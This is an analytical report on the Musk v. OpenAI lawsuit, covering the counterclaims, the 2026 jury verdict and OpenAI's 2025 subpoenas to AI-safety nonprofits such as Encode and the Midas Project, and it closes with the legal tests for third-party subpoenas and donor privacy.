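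The antitrust claims did worse because xAI relied on newspaper articles as evidence that OpenAI had told investors not to back its competitors, and could not produce a statement from a single investor. Musk had also offered to buy OpenAI's assets three weeks earlier, and the judge wrote that this undermined his claim that the restructuring would do him irreparable harm. She had called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires" at the February hearing.

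She still thought the public had a stake in the outcome. Because an unlawful conversion could do real damage, she offered a trial on the charitable-trust claim as early as that autumn. The whole case would probably not have been ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. Her reasoning was close to Encode's argument, though there is no evidence that its brief persuaded her. The offer also split the case, putting Musk's core claims on a fast track and leaving the rest for later.

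Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in the case on 11 April. Their brief, filed by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it, and one of them called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman (2025), *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief. The employees were offering facts, but she was by then deciding whether Musk's claims were legally adequate. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so more testimony about them makes no difference. Encode had filed its brief when she still had to consider the public interest. The different treatment of the two briefs probably reflects timing more than a judgment that Encode was right and the employees were wrong.

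### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI on 9 April 2025, the same day the San Francisco Foundation's coalition petitioned Bonta. OpenAI alleged that Musk could not bear that a company he had written off was succeeding without him, and that he had set out to destroy it and take its place.

OpenAI's account begins in March 2023, when Musk quietly incorporated xAI. Days later he backed the pause that FLI's open letter called for. OpenAI called the pause a "moratorium" that would have held it back while he caught up. His lawyer then demanded confidential records without mentioning the new company. In November 2023, as Altman was returning to his job, Musk shared a letter on X supposedly from unhappy OpenAI employees, which OpenAI called a hoax. The two lawsuits followed, along with letters urging the attorneys general to force an auction of the charity's assets and repeated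 insults on X.

The last item was the takeover bid. On 10 February 2025 Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter from xAI and a group of investors that offered $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected it four days later. OpenAI called the bid a sham and gave several reasons:

- The letter contained no evidence that the investors could pay.
- None of the investors had examined the business, and the letter said the price rested on financial projections that OpenAI had never shown them.
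- The figure was a joking reference to a character in an Iain Banks novel.
- One investor, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million and suggested on television that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI through discovery.

Baron's remark is the best of this evidence because it came from someone on Musk's side. The story about the novel proves little, since a buyer can choose a price for a frivolous reason and still intend to pay it. OpenAI also cited an Axios report that Musk's lawyers had offered to drop the bid if the company gave up its for-profit plan. That offer is consistent with a sham bid, but also with Musk wanting to stop the restructuring and being willing to buy the assets if he could not.

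Part of the damage OpenAI alleged was that the bid had artificially raised the floor for valuing the nonprofit's interest in the business. The nonprofit was about to exchange that interest for shares, so a higher valuation would have benefited it, even if it made the restructuring more expensive for everyone else. This makes the allegation awkward for OpenAI, because the nonprofit was one of the three OpenAI entities that sued.

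OpenAI made two legal claims, one for unfair competition under California law and one for interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. Both claims are based on the bid. OpenAI used the rest of the alleged campaign to show Musk's motive and to argue that he would do something similar again unless the court stopped him. It asked for damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction.

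If Musk was campaigning against OpenAI through every channel he could find, any money he gave to groups that criticised the company would be further evidence of that campaign. OpenAI could therefore argue that its critics' funding was relevant to the case, which is how the lawsuit came to matter to the nonprofits. But OpenAI's counterclaims do not accuse any safety nonprofit of taking part in the campaign. They name only Musk's lawyers and fellow investors as helping him.

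It comes closest in the passage about the moratorium, which does not name FLI. Musk may well have had a commercial reason to support a pause, as OpenAI claims, but that would not make the letter his project, because FLI addressed it to every laboratory and many signers had no rival company to protect.

On 12 August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI's counterclaims to proceed. She found its allegations about press statements, social media posts, legal filings and the bid legally sufficient, according to Invezz (2025), meaning that OpenAI would have a case if it could prove them. She did not decide whether it could. The same order dismissed several claims that Musk had tried to revive, The American Bazaar reports.

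### The August 2025 discovery order

Later that month OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to hand over its documents and communications about any bid. A court filing showed that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about helping to finance the bid (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg to help him finance xAI's*). Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent or made an offer, according to Fortune (2026).

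Meta replied that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and xAI. Musk's lawyers said OpenAI already had documents about the bid from both, and that its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI denied that the request was expansive, NDTV reports.

A magistrate judge, who handles discovery disputes for the trial judge, sided with Musk and Meta. The judge blocked further discovery on Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and on any role that Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it, though OpenAI could still seek the evidence later, Koenig reported on 29 August in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). OpenAI had also lost a discovery dispute in July, when Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered it to produce documents about Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*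 (2025).

Tyler Johnston and Max Tegmark received their subpoenas in the same month. The order did not concern them, and OpenAI could argue that Musk's dealings with nonprofits were relevant to his motives in the part of the case that was going to trial. But both of OpenAI's claims against Musk centered on the bid. If evidence about the bid could wait, OpenAI had little reason under its harassment theory to subpoena groups it had not accused of joining the campaign.

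### The case goes to a jury

OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed in October, asked the judge to end four of Musk's claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. To win, OpenAI had to show that there was no real dispute over the important facts.

On 15 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial. She called the evidence on the trust unclear, but Musk no longer had to show that he would probably win, only that there was something for a jury to decide. OpenAI had argued that he could not enforce any conditions because he had donated through an intermediary. She rejected this argument, partly because accepting it would have made many other charitable trusts harder to enforce. The ruling also matters to other donors who give through intermediaries.

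The most damaging document was a private note by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In September 2017, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who later joined its board, told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they became a for-profit benefit corporation within three months, "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that the judge cited the note when she let the fraud claims proceed. She also left the jury to decide whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI break its obligations.

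### The trial and the verdict

The trial began on 27 April 2026. It covered Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's charity. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit business dismantled.

Jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Musk told them that "it's not OK to steal a charity", and OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that he was trying to hurt a competitor. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who lost their board seats after voting to dismiss Altman in 2023, explained their votes, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

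Gonzalez Rogers largely kept extinction risk, the reason many of the safety nonprofits exist, from the jury. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that she thought it would be prejudicial for Russell to tell jurors that AGI might wipe out humanity, and that she did not allow the word "extinction".

The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. The law gave him two or three years, varying by claim, and he filed in August 2024. His charitable-trust claim was therefore too late if he had known enough to sue before August 2021. He testified that he had come to see what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) found this unconvincing, because old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested that he had felt betrayed years earlier. OpenAI had also announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. OpenAI says that it offered Musk shares,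 which he declined, and that he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new business.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge was not bound by their advisory verdict but adopted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). The claim against Microsoft failed along with the main one.

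Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), said the case left open how freely a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. The nonprofits had been asking the attorneys general much the same question. A finding about what Musk knew and when does not help or hurt their argument.

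### The appeal, the counterclaims and the nonprofits

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The appeal may be difficult because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the date on which Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact.

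The verdict also did not end the whole case, although some headlines suggested it had. The claims outside the fast track and OpenAI's counterclaims remained. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal before those were resolved. A week later, his team was preparing both the appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). No ruling on an appeal or on the counterclaims has come to light since. OpenAI has therefore never had to prove in court that Musk ran a harassment campaign or that his bid was a sham.

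Trial coverage by OPB, Michigan Public and Local News Matters mentions no evidence that Musk paid or directed the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed. This is only weak evidence that no such link exists, because the jury was not asked about one and the counterclaims were not on trial. The publicly known links are modest. Encode supported one part of one of Musk's motions, and Russell, who had endorsed Encode's brief, later testified at the trial. Musk's best-known gift to any of the seven groups was a donation to FLI in the year he helped found OpenAI.

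## OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to seven nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from groups that had criticised it. It had accused Musk of running a harassment campaign, and its lawyers wanted to know whether he was paying or working with any of these critics. By October NBC News had counted at least seven subpoenaed nonprofits, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Encode is the only one of the seven known to have filed a brief in the case.

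| Nonprofit | Role in Musk's lawsuit | When OpenAI served it | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed an amicus brief in December 2024 | Early August 2025, with a second subpoena for Nathan Calvin | Links to Musk and Meta, all funders, OpenAI's governance, SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | None | 19 August, with a second subpoena for Tyler Johnston | Links to Musk and Meta, all funders, OpenAI's governance and investors |
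| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | None reported | Max Tegmark in August, the institute on 2 October | Text not published; "quite broad", according to its executive director |
| LASST | No brief of its own | Date not reported | All funders, OpenAI's governance, SB 1047, AB 501 |
| Ekō | None | Date not reported | All funders, OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | None reported | Date not reported | Links to Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, OpenAI's governance |
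| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | None reported | Date not reported | Text not published |

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, argued that the Musk case could not explain this list. In a post that thezvi reprints, he pointed out that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed nothing in court but, like Encode, had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had a stake because he had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter with several of the recipients. He left out that Tyler Whitmer of LASST was the lead signatory of Encode's brief in his previous job, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask LASST about the lawsuit. But his description also fits the San Francisco Foundation and CANI. OpenAI does not seem to have subpoenaed every critic of the restructuring. The Tech Oversight Project, which published The OpenAI Files with the Midas Project, had not reported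 a subpoena by 20 October.

### The visits to Calvin and Johnston

Calvin was sitting down to dinner with his wife on a Tuesday evening when a sheriff's deputy knocked with a subpoena. He was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and told him to have a good night. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, dates this to early August and reports that OpenAI served Encode before Calvin. If early August is right, the date was probably Tuesday 12 August, because one of the demands cites an open letter that wasn't published until 4 August.

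Calvin objected mainly to the second subpoena. He thought OpenAI had no good reason to send someone to his home when it could ask Encode about Musk by writing to its corporate address, and had already done so. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that the company's outside law firm had used its standard vendor and that deputies often work part-time as process servers. He added that, as OpenAI understood it, the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, so the visit should not have surprised him.

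Both men may be describing the same calls. Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* cites a September report in the San Francisco Standard that Calvin had been getting strange calls for several days before the deputy found him in Washington, DC. If those calls came from the process server, OpenAI did give notice, but Calvin may not have understood what it was for.

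*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article in The Verge, reports that Johnston was travelling in California on 19 August when his roommate texted him at 7:07 pm to say that a man was knocking with legal documents. The man came from Smoking Gun Investigations, an Oklahoma firm whose website featured a smoking pistol. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the Midas Project.

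Calvin and Johnston were alarmed that the most valuable private company in the world had their home addresses and wanted their private messages. Neither describes a threat from the person at the door, though in Landymore's headline OpenAI's representatives make "threats" at critics' houses.

### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon published the list of demands himself on 10 October and invited people to judge what OpenAI had really been after. The phrase "You or ENCODE" in the text suggests that he was quoting the subpoena to Calvin. OpenAI wanted documents or communications on the following subjects:

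1. any part that Musk, his companies or his associates had played in founding Encode
2. any involvement of Musk, FLI, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg in Encode's lobbying, public statements or policy positions on OpenAI or the lawsuit
3. Encode's communications with those same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit
4. any donation, grant, loan or investment from Musk to Encode or Calvin, whether he had made it or only considered it
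5. all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution
6. OpenAI's governance and structure, and any actual or possible change to them
7. SB 53 and its potential impact on OpenAI, including any involvement of Musk in Encode's work on the bill
8. any involvement of Musk in the August open letter to OpenAI
9. Musk's takeover bid of February 2025, or any other bid for OpenAI or its assets

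Nos. 1, 4 and 8 are about Musk and people acting for him. They follow naturally from OpenAI's harassment claim, and Encode could answer them in a sentence if, as Calvin said, Musk had never funded it or spoken to its staff. Even thezvi, who is hostile to OpenAI throughout, found No. 4 reasonable. No. 9 is also at least mainly about Musk, but it concerns the takeover bid, and later that month a magistrate judge temporarily stopped further discovery on the bid.

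Nos. 2 and 3 are broader because they cover FLI in the same way as Musk and Zuckerberg. Encode and FLI are both safety nonprofits and had good reason to write to each other about OpenAI. No. 3 would have required Encode to produce any such emails, even if Musk knew nothing about them.

Request No. 5 does not mention Musk. It asks only for enough documents to identify the funders and their contributions, which made it less burdensome than it could have been. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary had told the Standard in September that the company wanted to know who funded its critics and whether those funders held shares in its competitors. Besides Musk and Zuckerberg, Al-Sibai mentions Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar as possible targets, because both had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Moskovitz's money supports a good deal of AI safety work, but a grant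 from Moskovitz would not show that Musk was harassing OpenAI.

No. 6 does not mention Musk either. Encode had spent most of a year campaigning on OpenAI's structure, so a full answer would have included its drafts, plans, and correspondence with allies and former OpenAI employees.

Request No. 7 caused the most anger. It mentioned Musk only as one example of what OpenAI wanted, so Encode would have had to hand over everything it had on SB 53, a bill it was helping to pass. Calvin said this covered his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI staff. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also drew attention to the former employees. SB 53 was partly meant to protect whistleblowers, and OpenAI could have learned from Encode's answer which of its own people had been talking to the bill's supporters.

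### What OpenAI wanted from the other groups

Kwon also published the subpoena to Johnston, which closely resembles the one to Calvin. OpenAI requested information about all of the Midas Project's funders and all the group's documents on OpenAI's governance. It added a request about actual or potential investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. The subpoena does not mention SB 53, as Kwon emphasized.

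Johnston wrote that the demands amounted, "practically speaking", to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed the restructuring. In a later interview that Landymore quotes, he dropped the qualification and said that OpenAI was asking for every former employee the group had spoken to. The first version is fairer, because OpenAI does not seem to have asked for a list of contacts, although a complete answer would have supplied one. Some of those contacts had spoken in confidence for The OpenAI Files, and the group held private information about people who had signed the open letter.

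The demands to LASST make it less likely that the SB 53 request in the subpoena to Encode was a drafting error. OpenAI reportedly wanted all of LASST's documents and communications on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. AB 501 had some bearing on the dispute with Musk, who was also trying to stop OpenAI's restructuring, but SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom had vetoed, had nothing to do with the company's corporate structure.

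Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Verge that her organisation's subpoena asked a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and then requested all its information on OpenAI's structure and governance. Months earlier, the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives and told them it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. OpenAI did not have to accept that statement, but Bell concluded that the company was on a "fishing expedition" to learn the foundation's strategy on the restructuring. She also thought the subpoenas were a distraction, because reporters were writing about them instead of who would control the assets of OpenAI's charity.

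### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

While its lawyers were seeking Encode's documents on SB 53, OpenAI was trying to limit what California could require of it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, put the company's proposal to Newsom on 11 August in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked the state to consider a developer compliant with California's requirements once it had either signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

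OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code. It had also agreed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for capabilities that matter to national security.

Lehane's proposal would have removed most of SB 53's force, though he did not name it. A company with a CAISI agreement could have counted as compliant without publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents to the state. Read literally, the proposal might even have exempted companies from the whistleblower protections. CAISI is not a regulator, and companies work with it voluntarily. The EU code is more demanding, but California would have had to rely on European officials to find out whether a company was following it.

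Lehane's best argument was that national bodies can carry out tests that a state cannot, because some of the work requires sensitive information and national security expertise. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. It also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if those laws held back their American competitors.

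The point about expertise would be a good reason for California not to test models itself, but SB 53 mainly makes companies disclose their own precautions and report what goes wrong. A federal test of a model's capabilities does not replace that disclosure and reporting. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds calls the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", or choosing whichever rules are easiest to satisfy. That seems right about the CAISI agreement but less fair to the EU code, which contains requirements similar to some that California was considering.

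### The SB 53 timetable

SB 53 was still before the Assembly when OpenAI served Encode and the Midas Project. In early September the bill lost a requirement for outside audits that would have taken effect in 2030, although there is no evidence that OpenAI's letter was the reason. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September and sent it back to a committee, which approved it 12 to 1 on 11 September, according to FastDemocracy. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly on 12 September and 29 to 8 in the Senate the next day.

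The bill went to Newsom on 23 September. The next day, groups that had worked on the harms of social media urged him to support it in a letter that Encode (2025) posted on its website. He signed the bill on 29 September.

Calvin is therefore right that OpenAI demanded his papers on the bill while legislators were still debating it. The dates are weaker evidence of OpenAI's motive. It was pursuing counterclaims against Musk that summer, which gave it an ordinary reason to collect evidence. It also served FLI three days after Newsom signed SB 53, so it cannot have sent all the subpoenas to stop the bill. Johnston suspected that another deadline mattered more, and wondered whether OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring.

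After the signing, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonising California's standards with federal ones. Calvin wrote that he laughed out loud when he saw this. Kwon went further than Lehane and said that OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill.

Kwon's statement may be accurate in the narrow sense that OpenAI never formally asked legislators to reject the bill or Newsom to veto it. But OpenAI did ask the state to treat it as compliant because of commitments it had made elsewhere, which amounts to asking for an exemption from the law. The Verge's statement that OpenAI had publicly fought the legislation is closer to the truth, though readers could take it to mean that the company had demanded a veto. OpenAI did not get the exemption. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports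 that in August 2026 the company requested a tougher version of SB 53, which would make companies monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

### Kwon's defence

The Standard's September report covered OpenAI's questions about Musk and Zuckerberg, and readers such as thezvi assumed the subpoenas asked about nothing else. On 10 October, Calvin disclosed the SB 53 request in a thread on X. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he had waited because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. Lehane's LinkedIn post helped persuade him to speak.

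Kwon replied the same day that Musk, who had repeatedly sued OpenAI, was trying to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode had been one of the first outsiders to file in support of Musk, and it had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon found it odd that a safety organisation would side with the owner of a competing AI company. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who stood to gain commercially from OpenAI's losses.

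In Kwon's account, a group that joins a legal fight should expect questions, and a subpoena is a routine step that carries no accusation or penalty. A recipient with nothing relevant can say so. When critics pointed to the word "all" in the SB 53 request, he answered that lawyers usually start with broad language and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He thought it unfair to focus on one word and ignore the hundreds of others that showed OpenAI's concern was Musk.

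Kwon also denied that OpenAI was hostile to regulation. He said it had been among the first companies to sign the EU code, let American and British government institutes test its models, and had told employees they were free to support SB 1047. He had the same questions about money and coordination for groups that had campaigned against the restructuring without going to court.

OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was paying its other critics, since he was attacking the company in several ways at once. Johnston objected to Kwon's suggestion that the Midas Project had sprung up after Musk sued, replying that it had existed for 19 months and that he had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. Nineteen months before October 2025 is March 2024, weeks after Musk first sued, so Kwon had the order of events roughly right. But the timing is very thin evidence of a connection, particularly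 as Johnston had publicly written that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

Kwon's explanation accounts for the requests about Musk but not for Nos. 5, 6 and 7. If OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk played a part in SB 53, it could have asked Encode only for documents that involved him, as it did with the open letter in No. 8. Kwon may be right that lawyers often request more than they expect to get, but a nonprofit with three employees has to find a lawyer before it can negotiate. Kwon also exaggerated Encode's role when he wrote that it "chose to join Elon's legal challenge". Encode had supported only part of one motion and was never a party to the case.

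Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered similar cases for 20 years, suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who are always aggressive and failed to supervise them, rather than planned to harass supporters of SB 53. He thought this explanation was less sinister but not much better. Kwon could have given the same explanation and apologised, but he defended the demands, so OpenAI's leadership took responsibility for them regardless of who drafted them.

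### Achiam and Toner

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, shared Calvin's thread and wrote that "this doesn't seem great". He said he was speaking for himself and possibly risking his whole career.

Achiam took no position on SB 53, but he thought whistleblower protections were important and commended Calvin for speaking up. He agreed with Kwon about Musk, who he said was "certainly out to get us" and had extensive reach. But he said OpenAI could fight Musk on the many things that were already public, and that it had plenty of constructive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53.

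He was mainly worried about what the company might become. He recalled the 2024 dispute over the non-disparagement terms OpenAI had imposed on departing staff, which he considered the company's most significant crisis so far. He concluded from it that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy", and he warned that it must not turn into "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He believed that a dangerous misuse of power grows out of many small, borderline decisions that nobody objects to, so he was objecting to this one. He also wrote that he would not work at OpenAI if it were not sincerely committed to good.

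Helen Toner, the former board member who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, was blunter. She praised some of OpenAI's work, including its research on monitoring how models reason and the safety reports it publishes with its models, but criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Her reaction is less surprising than Achiam's because she already had reasons to distrust Altman's company, but she similarly distinguished OpenAI's research staff from the people who handle its politics. Calvin did too, writing that he used OpenAI's products and that some of its safety research deserved praise.

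Criticism also came from outside AI safety. Jeremy Howard, whom thezvi describes as no friend of safety advocates, told Kwon that the published text did not seem to support his claims. Andrew Critch thought OpenAI had overreached but thanked it for using the courts "like a civilized institution", since courts at least expose such demands to legal criticism.

### What OpenAI received and what the subpoenas cost

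OpenAI got little or nothing from Encode. Calvin told Goldman that Encode formally objected and refused to hand over any documents, and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon's account is consistent with this. He wrote that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, that the exchanges had been civil, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. He added that discovery had closed and the matter was over.

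Lawyers told Johnston that the demands were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. By late October he had not handed over the full set of documents, and he has not said whether he provided any. The other five groups have not disclosed what, if anything, they gave OpenAI.

There is no public sign that OpenAI asked a judge to make any of the seven comply. That supports Kwon's claim that the broad wording was an opening position. It also fits the critics' view that OpenAI did not much need the documents, and that the demands had achieved their purpose once the groups received them. FLI's subpoena is the oddest in this respect, since it arrived eight days before Kwon announced that discovery was over.

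Calvin and thezvi both said a judge had rebuked OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. The Verge quotes the judge criticizing how much the company was trying to "drive through this opening". But the judge was discussing discovery about Musk's takeover bid and his past plans for OpenAI, and did not rule on the subpoenas to the nonprofits.

Refusing still took the nonprofits time and money. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that requests this broad require extensive searches and detailed replies, and that asking a court to cancel them would be just as expensive. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin estimated had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, but he still spent much of his time with lawyers and reporters. He told the Standard that if the aim was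 to make Encode's work harder, it had had some success.

The Midas Project had a longer-lasting problem with insurance. After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy cover against legal costs, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one told him the dispute between OpenAI and Musk was the reason. The others may have had different reasons, since a one-person group that investigates very rich companies is risky to insure anyway. Johnston does not claim to know that OpenAI intended this, but he pointed out that making an organisation uninsurable is another way to limit what it can say.

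## Were the subpoenas routine? The legal tests applied

Jason Kwon called OpenAI's subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". Nathan Calvin said the company had used its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon is right that American lawyers often subpoena people who aren't parties to a case. But in at least two of its nine requests to Encode, OpenAI probably used this ordinary procedure to demand things it had no right to see.

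### How a third-party subpoena works

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs subpoenas in federal lawsuits. A subpoena carries a court's name, but no judge has to read or approve it first. *Rule 45. Subpoena*, the Northern District of Illinois' copy of the rule, allows any lawyer who may practise in the court hearing the case to write and sign one. Any adult who is not a party can deliver it, so OpenAI did not need a sheriff's deputy to serve Calvin. The lawyer must send the other parties a copy before the subpoena is served, so Musk's lawyers should have seen each one before the nonprofit did.

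Under Rule 26, the sender may request only material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case, in the wording of the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, which took effect in 2015. To judge proportionality, courts consider factors such as the importance of the issues, the money at stake and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Rule 45 also protects outsiders by requiring the sender to take reasonable steps to spare them undue burden or expense. A court can make a sender who fails to do so pay the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees.

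A recipient can refuse to produce documents by sending the sender a written objection within 14 days or by the production deadline, whichever comes first. Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court* explains that the recipient then doesn't have to produce anything unless a court orders it. The sender can negotiate or file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order production. If the judge grants the motion, the order must protect a recipient who isn't a party to the case from significant expense. Many courts count the labour of gathering and reviewing documents as part of that expense, and sometimes lawyers' fees, according to guidance from U.S. Courts. A recipient can also ask the judge to quash, or cancel, the subpoena before the sender goes to court. The judge must quash or narrow a subpoena that demands privileged material or imposes an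 undue burden.

These rules support part of Kwon's account. He wrote that subpoenas do not "carry penalties", and a nonprofit that objected in time risked no penalty until a judge ruled against it. But a court can hold someone in contempt for ignoring a subpoena. Encode therefore had about two weeks to object, while it was trying to get SB 53 through the legislature.

### A group's right to keep its supporters private

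Some of what OpenAI wanted may also have been privileged. Associational privilege, the First Amendment protection for a group's members, donors and internal communications, goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had demanded the NAACP's membership lists, and when the group refused, a state court held it in contempt and fined it $100,000. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the NAACP's lawyers argued that publishing the names would invite repression and economic reprisals against members. The Supreme Court protected the lists, recognising that a government can infringe people's freedom to associate without meaning to if its demands discourage them from joining a group.

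Donors gained stronger protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give the state attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. The Supreme Court struck down the rule 6–3, as SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) reports. The majority found that the rule burdened donors' First Amendment rights and was not narrowly tailored to an important government interest. UC Davis School of Law's *SCOTUS Invalidates California Political Donor Disclosure Requirements* notes that the state was supposed to keep the information confidential but had leaked some of it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the state should have to meet the narrow-tailoring standard only when disclosure imposes a severe burden.

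In April 2026, months after OpenAI had stopped pursuing the nonprofits' documents, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a state attorney general's subpoena for donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a nonprofit. The justices unanimously found that the subpoena injured the group before any court had enforced it, because the demand itself would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). First Choice could therefore go to federal court without waiting for a state court to order it to comply (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026). The decision weakens Kwon's suggestion that a subpoena is harmless because the recipient can object. But it concerns when a group may sue a state official and does not settle what a private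 company may demand in a lawsuit.

In all three cases the group was resisting a government, whereas OpenAI is a company. Federal courts recognise the privilege even when everyone in the lawsuit is private, because the First Amendment restrains governments and a court is part of the government. OpenAI would have needed a court order to get documents from an unwilling nonprofit.

### The Perry test

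The leading case on the privilege in California's federal courts came from a lawsuit over Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in the state. Two same-sex couples who challenged the measure demanded its sponsors' campaign communications, including private discussions of strategy and advertising. The trial judge thought the privilege protected, at most, the names of ordinary volunteers. Judge Raymond Fisher (2009), in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, rejected that view on behalf of the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the Oakland court that heard Musk's case. His opinion, which the court amended in January 2010, sets out a test with two steps:

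1. The group must offer some evidence that disclosure would discourage people from associating with it. It can point to harassment, to members leaving or new ones staying away, or to other consequences that would make people less willing to take part.
2. If the group does so, the side that wants the documents must show a need that outweighs this harm. The information must be highly relevant to the lawsuit and unavailable from other sources, and the request must avoid intruding on the group's activities more than necessary.

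The evidence for step 1 need not be strong. The Proposition 8 campaign submitted statements from several people, including a member of its executive committee who said that disclosure would drastically change how he communicated in future and that he would think seriously before sponsoring another measure. Fisher thought the evidence lacked detail but accepted it. He added that a confidentiality order would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

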